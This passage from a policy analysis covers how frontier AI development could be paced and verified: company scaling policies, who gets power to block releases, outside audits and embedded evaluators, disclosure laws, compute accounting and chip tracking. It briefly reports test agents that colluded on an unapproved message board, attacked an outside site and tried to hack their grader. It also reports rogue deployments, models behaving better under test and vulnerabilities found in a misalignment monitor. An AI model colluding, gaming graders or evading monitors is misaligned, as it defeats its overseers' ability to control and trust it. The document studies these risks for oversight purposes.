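The prediction that assessors would be lenient is harder to answer. Commercial pressure could weaken a compute cap too, since a legislature that pressures assessors can also raise a cap from 10% to 30%, but everyone would see the number change. Leniency in a safety case is easier to miss, because an assessor might accept one doubtful assumption, buried in hundreds of pages of technical argument, that few people outside the company understand. A cap or a fixed wait therefore has an advantage while the science is immature, even though neither can be used to identify the most dangerous model.

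### How the companies' own frameworks have worked

Companies have voluntarily made development conditional on safeguards since 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for the safeguards in place. When a critic called the conditions vague, Hubinger pointed out that the promise appeared in bold on the second page. He also thought the conditions and safeguards of the time were insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe.

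OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version set two thresholds for AI that improves AI. A model reached the "high" level if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reached the "critical" level if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

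Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to warn that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which is one of the policy's thresholds.

Whether a company has met a definition like that can depend on a few judgments. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests the line is a doubling. On METR's central figures for the company's acceleration and AI's share of it, AI alone had raised the speed by a factor of about 1.7, below the line. Tadepalli attributes a smaller share to AI, which would put the factor below 1.45. But the top of METR's confidence interval, with AI's share still at 80%, gives about 2.4, well over the line.

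The training halts that companies announced in 2026 were not triggered by thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's halt followed the July break-ins. Anthropic's six-week delay depends partly on a safety condition, since the company can extend it if security and alignment still fall short. Its pause on new releases also holds until a safety condition is met, and Anthropic alone decides when to end either one.

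Companies have also loosened their promises. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. It changed the policy as models were approaching the thresholds for automated research and a pause was becoming more expensive, which is when a company is most likely to abandon a voluntary commitment.

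Companies are also reluctant to act on ambiguous evidence. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a promise to pause only if competitors do the same may therefore be harder to get than an outright pause, even though it asks for less. The promise commits a company to acting on uncertain evidence about what its rivals will do, which companies seldom do. Irving thinks a company may find it easier to stop first, on its own terms, and resume if nobody follows. The same difficulty applies to safety thresholds, since executives who have promised to stop when a model becomes dangerous will still be arguing about the evidence when the next training run is due.

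### Who should hold the power to block

Under a voluntary framework, the company that would lose money from a halt also decides whether one is necessary. Amodei proposes letting the government block internal training and use as well as public releases. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei adds that officials should follow a well-defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

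A good process could require officials to publish their reasons and hear the company's reply, but they would still lack the evidence they need. Lifland therefore thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable for now, and Westover expects that even writing down what a good safety case should contain will be hard. Without agreed criteria, officials would also struggle to defend themselves against accusations of bias.

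Another option is a board of experts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes one for a centralised project to build artificial general intelligence. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or refuse important decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. The project would need an affirmative safety case before each new stage, and its leaders and technical staff would each have ways to start an emergency pause. The staff's role seems worth copying, since people running experiments may see a problem months before it reaches a board. The rest is harder to transfer to an industry of competing companies, because many people qualified to serve on the board have worked for one of the developers it would judge.

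Lawmakers would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a rule permits a 1% chance of catastrophe and competent assessors give estimates ranging from 0.5% to 8%. The model stays blocked if the company has to prove that it is safe, but goes ahead if the government has to prove that the risk is unacceptable. Since the evidence will often be this unclear, the choice could matter more than the 1% limit. Amodei has referred both to blocking models that lack matching safeguards, which puts the burden on the company, and to a power to block unacceptable risks, which seems to leave it with the government.

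The law also needs to say what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the model can then go ahead, companies have an incentive to submit more paperwork than officials can review in time. If it stays blocked, an understaffed agency can stop development by accident. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, an agency that couldn't reach a decision could extend the wait instead of approving the model or banning it indefinitely.

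In passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to set stricter rules than the federal government. Without protection from liability, a developer that got a weak safety case past the assessors could still lose in court if its model caused harm, which gives it a reason to do better than the minimum they would accept.

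## Independent audits, embedded evaluators and standards bodies

Enforcing a safety standard takes several institutions. In financial reporting, a standards board writes the accounting rules, accounting firms check companies' books against them, and a public body inspects the accounting firms. Investors and the securities regulator read the results, and the regulator can punish a company for false accounts. A standard for frontier AI needs someone to do each of these jobs, and the proposals of 2026 differ mainly in who would do them.

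"Audit" can refer to several kinds of work. In a compliance audit, outsiders check whether a company follows its published rules. In a model evaluation, they measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. In an investigation, they try to answer a specific question, such as why a group of agents broke out of a test. A company with weak rules can pass a compliance audit while building a dangerous model, so a law that requires "audits" without specifying the kind may not require much.

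### Four designs for outside testing

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts. Companies would provide most of its funding so that it could afford leading researchers and large amounts of compute.

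The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as frontier. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Companies would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own and keep them secret, because a company can train a model to do well on a test it knows.

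Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis said he wanted the watchdog working before the end of the year. Three days after he published the plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model.

Musk would have competing labs test each other's models. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes his plan, in which the leading companies would talk every few weeks and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. The government would act only if one of them reported a security problem that the developer was not fixing. Musk doubts that officials who don't work on frontier models can judge whether one is ready for release.

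OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives most of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it, and once it had enough experts, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would also certify private assessors to periodically examine security, monitoring, internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement at the frontier companies. Separately, each large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following its own safety framework and the law.

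In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

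| | Hassabis | Musk | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirement | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nobody in particular | Congress and CAISI | The government |
| Who tests | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | Rival companies | CAISI and private assessors | An agency or private testers |
| Who approves the testers | The government oversees the body | Nobody | CAISI certifies the assessors | The government |
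| Who receives the findings | The body | Rivals, and the government if a problem persists | CAISI; developers also publish its evaluation findings | The government |
| What follows from a failure | Nothing at first; later, no deployment in the US | Pressure from rivals, then possible government action | Advice, and a public explanation from the developer | The government may block or reverse the release |

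All four would let outsiders examine a model before its public release. This would be a considerable change for an industry that has mostly reported on itself. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Altman, Musk and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised Hassabis's plan.

They disagree most about the power to block a release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique of the plan, treats the lack of a veto as the plan's central question. Supporters see it as an advantage. Dean Ball, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, argued that having a civilian agency do the testing, mostly outside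 classified channels, would keep the testing from turning into a licensing regime.

OpenAI's version relies on embarrassment. The developer has to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, so a company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to defend that decision in public and perhaps in court. This might restrain a company with a reputation to protect, but it would do much less to restrain one that was behind in the race and had little to lose.

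The plans also cover different models, because Amodei's uses a compute threshold and Hassabis's uses benchmarks. With a compute threshold, a regulator can know before training begins that a model will need testing, whereas a benchmark score isn't available until the model exists. But companies keep learning to build equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models it was meant to cover. Benchmarks would avoid this problem if the body kept them up to date.

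Musk is right that the companies have the most expertise, but they would have conflicts of interest in reviewing their rivals' models. A reviewer would get an early look at a competitor's product and a chance to delay it. Both companies would also have a reason to be lenient, because the competitor would soon be reviewing the reviewer's own model. Most of the large developers share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but its members do not show each other unreleased models. Musk's xAI had not joined the Forum when he made the proposal.

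### What the law requires

The requirements for frontier developers in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act focus far more on disclosure than on outside testing.

| Law or code | What the company must disclose | Outside testing or audit | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and serious incidents | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Up to $1 million per violation |
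| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Not required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and serious incidents, to regulators | Companies may test their own models, but the European Commission can run its own evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict a model |
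| EU code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model, to the EU's AI Office | Required, with exceptions | None of its own |

The EU code comes closest to compulsory outside testing. It is voluntary, but signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they searched and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators.

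California's rule on outside evaluators is weaker, because a large developer that used none can comply by saying so. Illinois has since passed a third state law, SB 315, and Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. He supported them because nobody yet knew what the dangers would look like, and he hoped disclosure would provide the evidence for better rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding tests.

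Disclosure laws of this kind leave each company to write its own safety framework, so a company can keep all its promises by promising little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) therefore wants minimum federal standards for what a framework must contain. Auditors could then check a company against those standards as well as its own promises.

Lawmakers have also begun to address who may audit. A draft federal bill from June, described in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations" to audit whether developers meet their transparency duties. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, more than the $84 million minimum that IFP recommends.

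In September, two California bills on AI auditing had passed the legislature and awaited the governor's decision. Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for both in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 would set up a process to designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and follow independence rules. As Lehane describes them, the bills would create a supply of approved auditors but would not require frontier developers to hire one.

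The federal government has been restricting models without a published standard. A June executive order asked companies to voluntarily show the government unreleased models. By mid-July, according to Axios, officials had intervened twice over fears about hacking, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Without published criteria, companies can't tell in advance what would satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike. Published tests would help with both problems, so even people who oppose new powers to block models have reason to want them.

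### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

An outside tester who receives a finished model for 30 days learns little about how the company built it or how its staff have used it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period, with access similar to an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei said embedded evaluators should check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them. He called this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable.

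The bank examiners Amodei cites as a precedent work for the government. A bank can't choose or remove them and must show them its records, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices.

Even with those powers, examiners can see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found. AI evaluators face the same difficulty without the legal powers. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

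Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also using SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. All the large American developers are under some pressure to do something similar, because the White House Accord of September commits its signatories to working with outside auditors or evaluators.

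Six METR employees were given workspace and equipment at Anthropic and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish. Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive material, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

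METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, which ran from August to October, shows what these terms mean in practice. The evaluators had sole control of their methods and conclusions, and they could ask researchers what the company's internal figures meant. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. An employee could probably have tried them, and an evaluator with a bank examiner's powers could have required Anthropic to provide access.

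METR's clearest example of inside access at OpenAI is a three-week visit in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misalignment. METR reported in October that they had discovered several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI also now requires an alignment evaluation before a model goes into broader internal use, but its own staff may run that evaluation, so it doesn't amount to outside assessment.

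### What outsiders have found so far

METR's investigation of the July break-in shows what access can reveal. Hugging Face could see only that something had attacked it. METR had records of what the agents had written and done, and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Amodei drew on these findings when he described agents that sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading them.

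Those details affect the remedy. If the agents had only wanted the answers, better protection for the answer key might have been enough. Their interest in the scoring itself suggests that training had taught them to pursue high scores, which is harder to correct. An outsider testing the finished model through its public interface would have had little chance of learning this.

The investigation took place afterwards, so it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have stopped the attack. METR had already identified the general danger in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission, but could not yet make these deployments hard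 to shut down. It expected the agents to get better at this within months. No law obliged any of the four companies to respond to the assessment.

Outside reviewers can also make a company correct its claims. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research. METR published its original review together with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. Publication seems to have put enough pressure on Anthropic without a legal penalty. But the correction required little of Anthropic, and it is much less clear that publication alone would make a company give up weeks of progress.

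### Independence, staff and immature tests

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study of acceleration, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. About two and a half full-time people did the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of the people involved, since an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client company would normally have a conflict of interest. This criticism is fair, but it is hard to find people who understand frontier training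 and don't know anyone who does it, so strict rules would shrink a field that is already very small.

The way auditors are paid is easier to reform. OpenAI's plan would have each developer hire its own compliance auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client. A regulator could instead collect a fee from all developers and assign the auditors itself. Hassabis's body would work somewhat like this, since the industry would fund it and no single company could switch to a different auditor. But the largest companies would still supply most of the money, and probably many of the experts.

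Certification also raises a worry about regulatory capture. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which partly answers this objection, but a small company with a frontier model would still face the process. Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The FAA, which Amodei uses as a template, lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work. A congressional investigation criticised that practice after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

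Assessing four companies every quarter would take roughly ten full-time evaluators. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 27 person-weeks, and sixteen such assessments a year would take about 440. Ten evaluators is not many, but all of them would need to understand frontier training, and they would be answering only one question at each company. Tests for biological weapons or for alignment would need other specialists.

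Evaluators with deep access also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Still, a rule that put evaluators inside every frontier company would spread valuable secrets to organisations with much smaller security budgets.

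The tests themselves are immature, which is a deeper problem than any of these. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to talk about "verifying" safety. She points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

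For now, she would rather have evaluators produce new evidence than certify old claims, and she wants them to publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry, who gain less from going fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose friendly ones. METR's report on the July incident came fairly close to this. It described the methods in detail but did not include the prompts or code.

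An accounting firm can issue a short opinion and keep the client's books private because accountants largely agree on what the opinion means. There is no such agreement about what it means to call an AI model safe, so readers learn little from an evaluator's verdict unless the evaluator also publishes its reasons. Mature standards would reduce the need for disclosure, but they will be hard to develop without a good deal of disclosure first.

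### What an audit can show about pace

METR's autumn study is also the best example of an outside measurement of speed. The public sees product launches, which a company can hurry or delay for commercial reasons. METR could use the dates when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, including models the company never released. It could also check whether faster growth in training compute explained the acceleration, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident it did not.

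An outsider can also correct the company's impressions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls in October that the best internal model had made their own work about 12 times faster on average. METR gave the polls little weight compared with its own estimate that progress on the models had roughly doubled in speed. The two figures measure different things, since an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still spend days waiting for a training run. A regulator who had only the staff's answers could easily have set the wrong limit on pace.

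Publishing evidence about the speed of AI development might accelerate it, a risk that most safety findings don't carry. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that the missing details could show other companies how to go faster. A government assessor could review the unredacted evidence without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the assessor. METR wrote that its readers already had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

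Audits have to be frequent to keep up with a fast-moving company. At twice the old rate of progress, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic covered as much progress as 22 weeks would have before, and an annual audit would cover two years' worth. The company might have replaced every model in the report by the time the auditor delivered it. This is a strong reason to prefer embedded evaluators, who can report a change when they see it, to the annual compliance audits in OpenAI's plan.

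But faster reporting doesn't itself slow training. When METR published its finding in November, no law required Anthropic to respond, whether by delaying its next model's training, moving chips out of research or keeping its newest model from its researchers. Anthropic announced a delay and a short waiting period at the end of that month, but both measures are voluntary and it can end them. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents, and those decisions were voluntary too.

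Compulsory testing could cause some delay by itself, though mainly at release. Suppose a company normally spends 30 days on its own checks between finishing a model and selling it. Testing by the standards body during those 30 days would not delay the launch, but testing that started only after the company's checks would make customers wait an extra month. In both cases, the company's researchers can use the model throughout, so the next generation arrives at almost the same time. The delay would matter more if the government could also block internal use, as Amodei proposed later.

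A law needs a second rule to turn a finding about pace into a slower pace. For example, if outside evaluators find that AI has doubled a company's rate of progress, the rule might require the company to cut its research compute or wait 60 days before using each new model. Lawmakers would then have to define what counts as AI-driven progress, a question Lorica also raises, and they would face the same measurement disputes as Anthropic does with its own threshold.

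Two of the proposals would allow such a rule but don't include one. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and to inform policymakers about the pace of development, but its plan doesn't specify a pace at which they should act. Hassabis would allow his standards body to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies "if deemed necessary". He doesn't specify who would decide, what evidence they would need or what would happen to a company that refused.

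## Checking that a company or a country keeps to a slower pace

An auditor can check a safety standard by examining something specific, such as a model, a set of test results or the security of a server room. If the standard calls for a test of hacking ability, the auditor can run the test on the model, and the company's other chips don't affect the score. To check a pace limit, the auditor has to rule out excess research anywhere in the company. If a company under a 15% compute cap claims that no more than 15% of its compute goes to capability research, a single data centre that the auditor doesn't know about could make that claim false.

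According to Lifland, such a claim can fail in two ways. The auditor may see the chips but accept a wrong account of what they are doing, or some of the chips may be out of the auditor's sight. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, split each of these problems in two, so a verifier has to establish four things:

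- The declared work took place as the company described it.
- That work obeys the rule.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centre is missing from the declaration.

A company or country that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose auditors would detect false descriptions, forbidden jobs and secret work at known sites 95% of the time, but find a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. A well-informed cheat would use a hidden data centre, so the system would catch about 30% of violations, and better inspection of known sites would not raise that figure.

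Baker and colleagues try to verify only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Checking smaller uses would take more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing.

### Auditing a company's compute report

Under Larsen and Dean's plan, an outside auditor would check each two-week compute report. The report would include the compute split, the random sample of projects, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. Readers could then see whether the unexplained part was growing. A company would publish 26 reports a year, so auditors would probably have to automate much of the checking.

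By sampling projects, an auditor can test whether the company has labelled its jobs correctly, but can't find jobs that are missing from the log. To find those, the auditor has to compare the log with the company's stock of chips. Suppose a company owns or rents the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, which could supply 168 million chip-hours over 14 days. If the log accounts for 150 million and the company reports 12 million as idle, 6 million, or 3.6% of the total, are unaccounted for. The gap might come from faulty logging or concealed research, and the auditor would have to find out which.

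This comparison is reliable only if the inventory is accurate. An auditor could check the number of chips against purchase records and cloud contracts, or visit the data centres and count them. Auditors also need to check how long the chips were idle. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, then checking whether the declared jobs account for that work. Auditors could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the result the company reported.

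Companies and auditors would need common rules for counting compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that ambiguities in how developers count compute create loopholes in laws that depend on it. They want accounting standards that are hard to game, apply consistently across companies, and don't discourage developers from reducing risk. A compute cap could easily discourage risk reduction. If it counted classifiers that detect misuse as capability work, for example, a company could free up compute for research by running fewer of them.

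Some developers might split or alter their computing jobs to stay outside a rule, a practice researchers call compute structuring. Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could probably detect it, as they explain in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. That would help with companies that rent their chips, but a developer with its own data centres has no outside provider to detect the practice.

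### What a 6% error does to a compute cap

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have a strong motive to evade it. They think that with extra measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. No company has yet used the system, so this figure is better read as a design target than as a measured error rate.

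The effect depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the reported research figure, a company that reports 15% might actually be using 15.9%, which hardly matters. The table uses the more cautious reading, 6% of all the company's compute, and the earlier toy calculation with *p* at 0.5 and a starting share of 66%.

| Cap | True share with the full error | Time for 12 months' progress if the company obeys | Time with the full error | Share of the delay lost |
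|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 22 months | 19 months | 27% |
| 15% | 21% | 25 months | 21 months | 30% |
| 10% | 16% | 31 months | 24 months | 34% |
| 5% | 11% | 44 months | 29 months | 45% |

At a 15% cap, a company that exploited the full margin of error would shorten a 13-month delay by about four months, leaving most of it in place. At a 5% cap, the company could do more than twice the research it was permitted, which would cut the delay by nearly half.

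A regulator could allow for the error by setting the reported limit at 9%, so that the true share stayed at or below 15%. Honest companies would then be limited to 9%, while a company that cheated would get 15%. The margin protects the public from too fast a pace, but only more accurate auditing would protect honest companies from a dishonest rival.

### Does every way of slowing down need this accounting?

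Lifland argues that nearly all pacing proposals "less extreme than shutting off the GPUs" (the chips that do most AI work) need verified accounts of how companies use their compute. Eight days later, Larsen and Dean wrote that nearly every approach "strongly benefits" from such accounts, a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

The argument is convincing for waiting periods, since any chips missing from the accounts could be running the new model. It is also convincing for rules that require approval before a large training run, because an agency can't learn from applications about runs nobody applied for.

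Other limits can be checked with much less information. Release dates are public, so a rule allowing one frontier release every six months could be checked without chip records, though it would do little to slow research inside the company.

Lifland allows that delays to training runs might not need full accounting either. He objects that they leave a software overhang, which is a reason to want a different policy but doesn't show that a delay is hard to check. A frontier run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks and involves many people, so an embedded evaluator or any employee willing to report it would have a fair chance of noticing.

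A minimum is also easier to verify than a maximum. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip some of the four checks if the claim is narrow enough, such as a claim only that a company did some particular work. If a company promises to spend 10 million chip-hours on safety research, it can prove this by showing the auditor that research, and a hidden data centre wouldn't make the promise false. If it promises 25% of its compute instead, the auditor needs to know the company's total compute, including any hidden chips.

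The law can also make up for imperfect accounting. IFP thinks the United States may be able to enforce a domestic limit without new technology, by relying on the threat of legal action. Executives who signed a false report would risk prosecution, and they would have to trust everyone who knew about it to keep quiet. So a domestic compute cap could probably start with fairly rough accounting and refine it later. Rival governments can't take each other to court in the same way, so they need stronger evidence.

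A complete halt is the easiest limit to verify, because inspectors only have to confirm that the machines are off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville, 2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres, with inspectors and satellites to check. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. IFP makes the same point about moderate limits, warning that without progress in verification, pacing could "become a euphemism for pausing".

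### Finding the chips

An agreement between countries has to begin with a count of the relevant chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and asked which of their checks would fail first as dangerous models needed less compute. They concluded that governments could keep watching declared sites and tracking newly made chips, but could no longer find hidden ones.

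New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry that would follow each chip from the factory to its owner. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the countries in the agreement stop production at any factory that refuses to take part.

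A registry started now would have to account for millions of chips already in use. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch has traced only about 3 million chips, 15% of the total, to specific buildings. It searched only for very large sites and used public sources, so governments with access to sales records and intelligence should be able to locate more.

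Owners of smuggled chips have good reason to stay out of a registry. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. That was enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Congress is considering a partial remedy in the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers are negotiating as part of the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would require exported chips to have a way to show whether anyone had diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose between several methods, including electronic location checks and periodic audits at the sites where the chips are supposed to be. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, whereas nuclear inspectors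 rely on surprise. The department would also have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to verify a slowdown in 2027, but the bill is meant to catch smugglers.

Satellites can find large data centres without the owner's help. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Sites for frontier pretraining are much larger than this, so a country would find it hard to hide one. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to search. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other checks. An image also can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers.

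If governments kept a registry of every new chip, no more could reach secret sites, so governments would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of an agreement. This is a strong reason to set up the registry early, even if nobody has decided on a limit.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gave similar ratings for inspections. The table combines these ratings with Baker and colleagues' judgments about sensors and people.

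| Check | What it can establish | Readiness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips a declared site holds | Established | Intrusive |
| Remote video inspection | The same | Relatively established | Less effective than a visit |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that people know about | Usable with little preparation | Depends on the loyalty of those involved |
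| Power meters for a whole site | Roughly how much computing takes place | Usable now | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Software that classifies jobs | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Lacks systematic tests against deliberate evasion |
| Network taps and sensors near the chips | Whether the declared jobs match what the chips did | Needs research and testing | Needs secure equipment that both sides trust |
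| Meters built into the chips | How many calculations each chip has done | Years away | Needs new or redesigned chips |

Current methods are good at counting chips but fairly poor at identifying what the chips are being used for. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists both the amount of compute and its allocation among the things that can be verified now or soon. The evidence is stronger for the amount. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to fool it.

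A laboratory result from November suggests that sensors could help detect forbidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil to measure the electric current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training a model or doing inference, which means running a finished model. He fitted a statistical model to only the idle and inference readings, so that it would flag anything that didn't look like permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training he had disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

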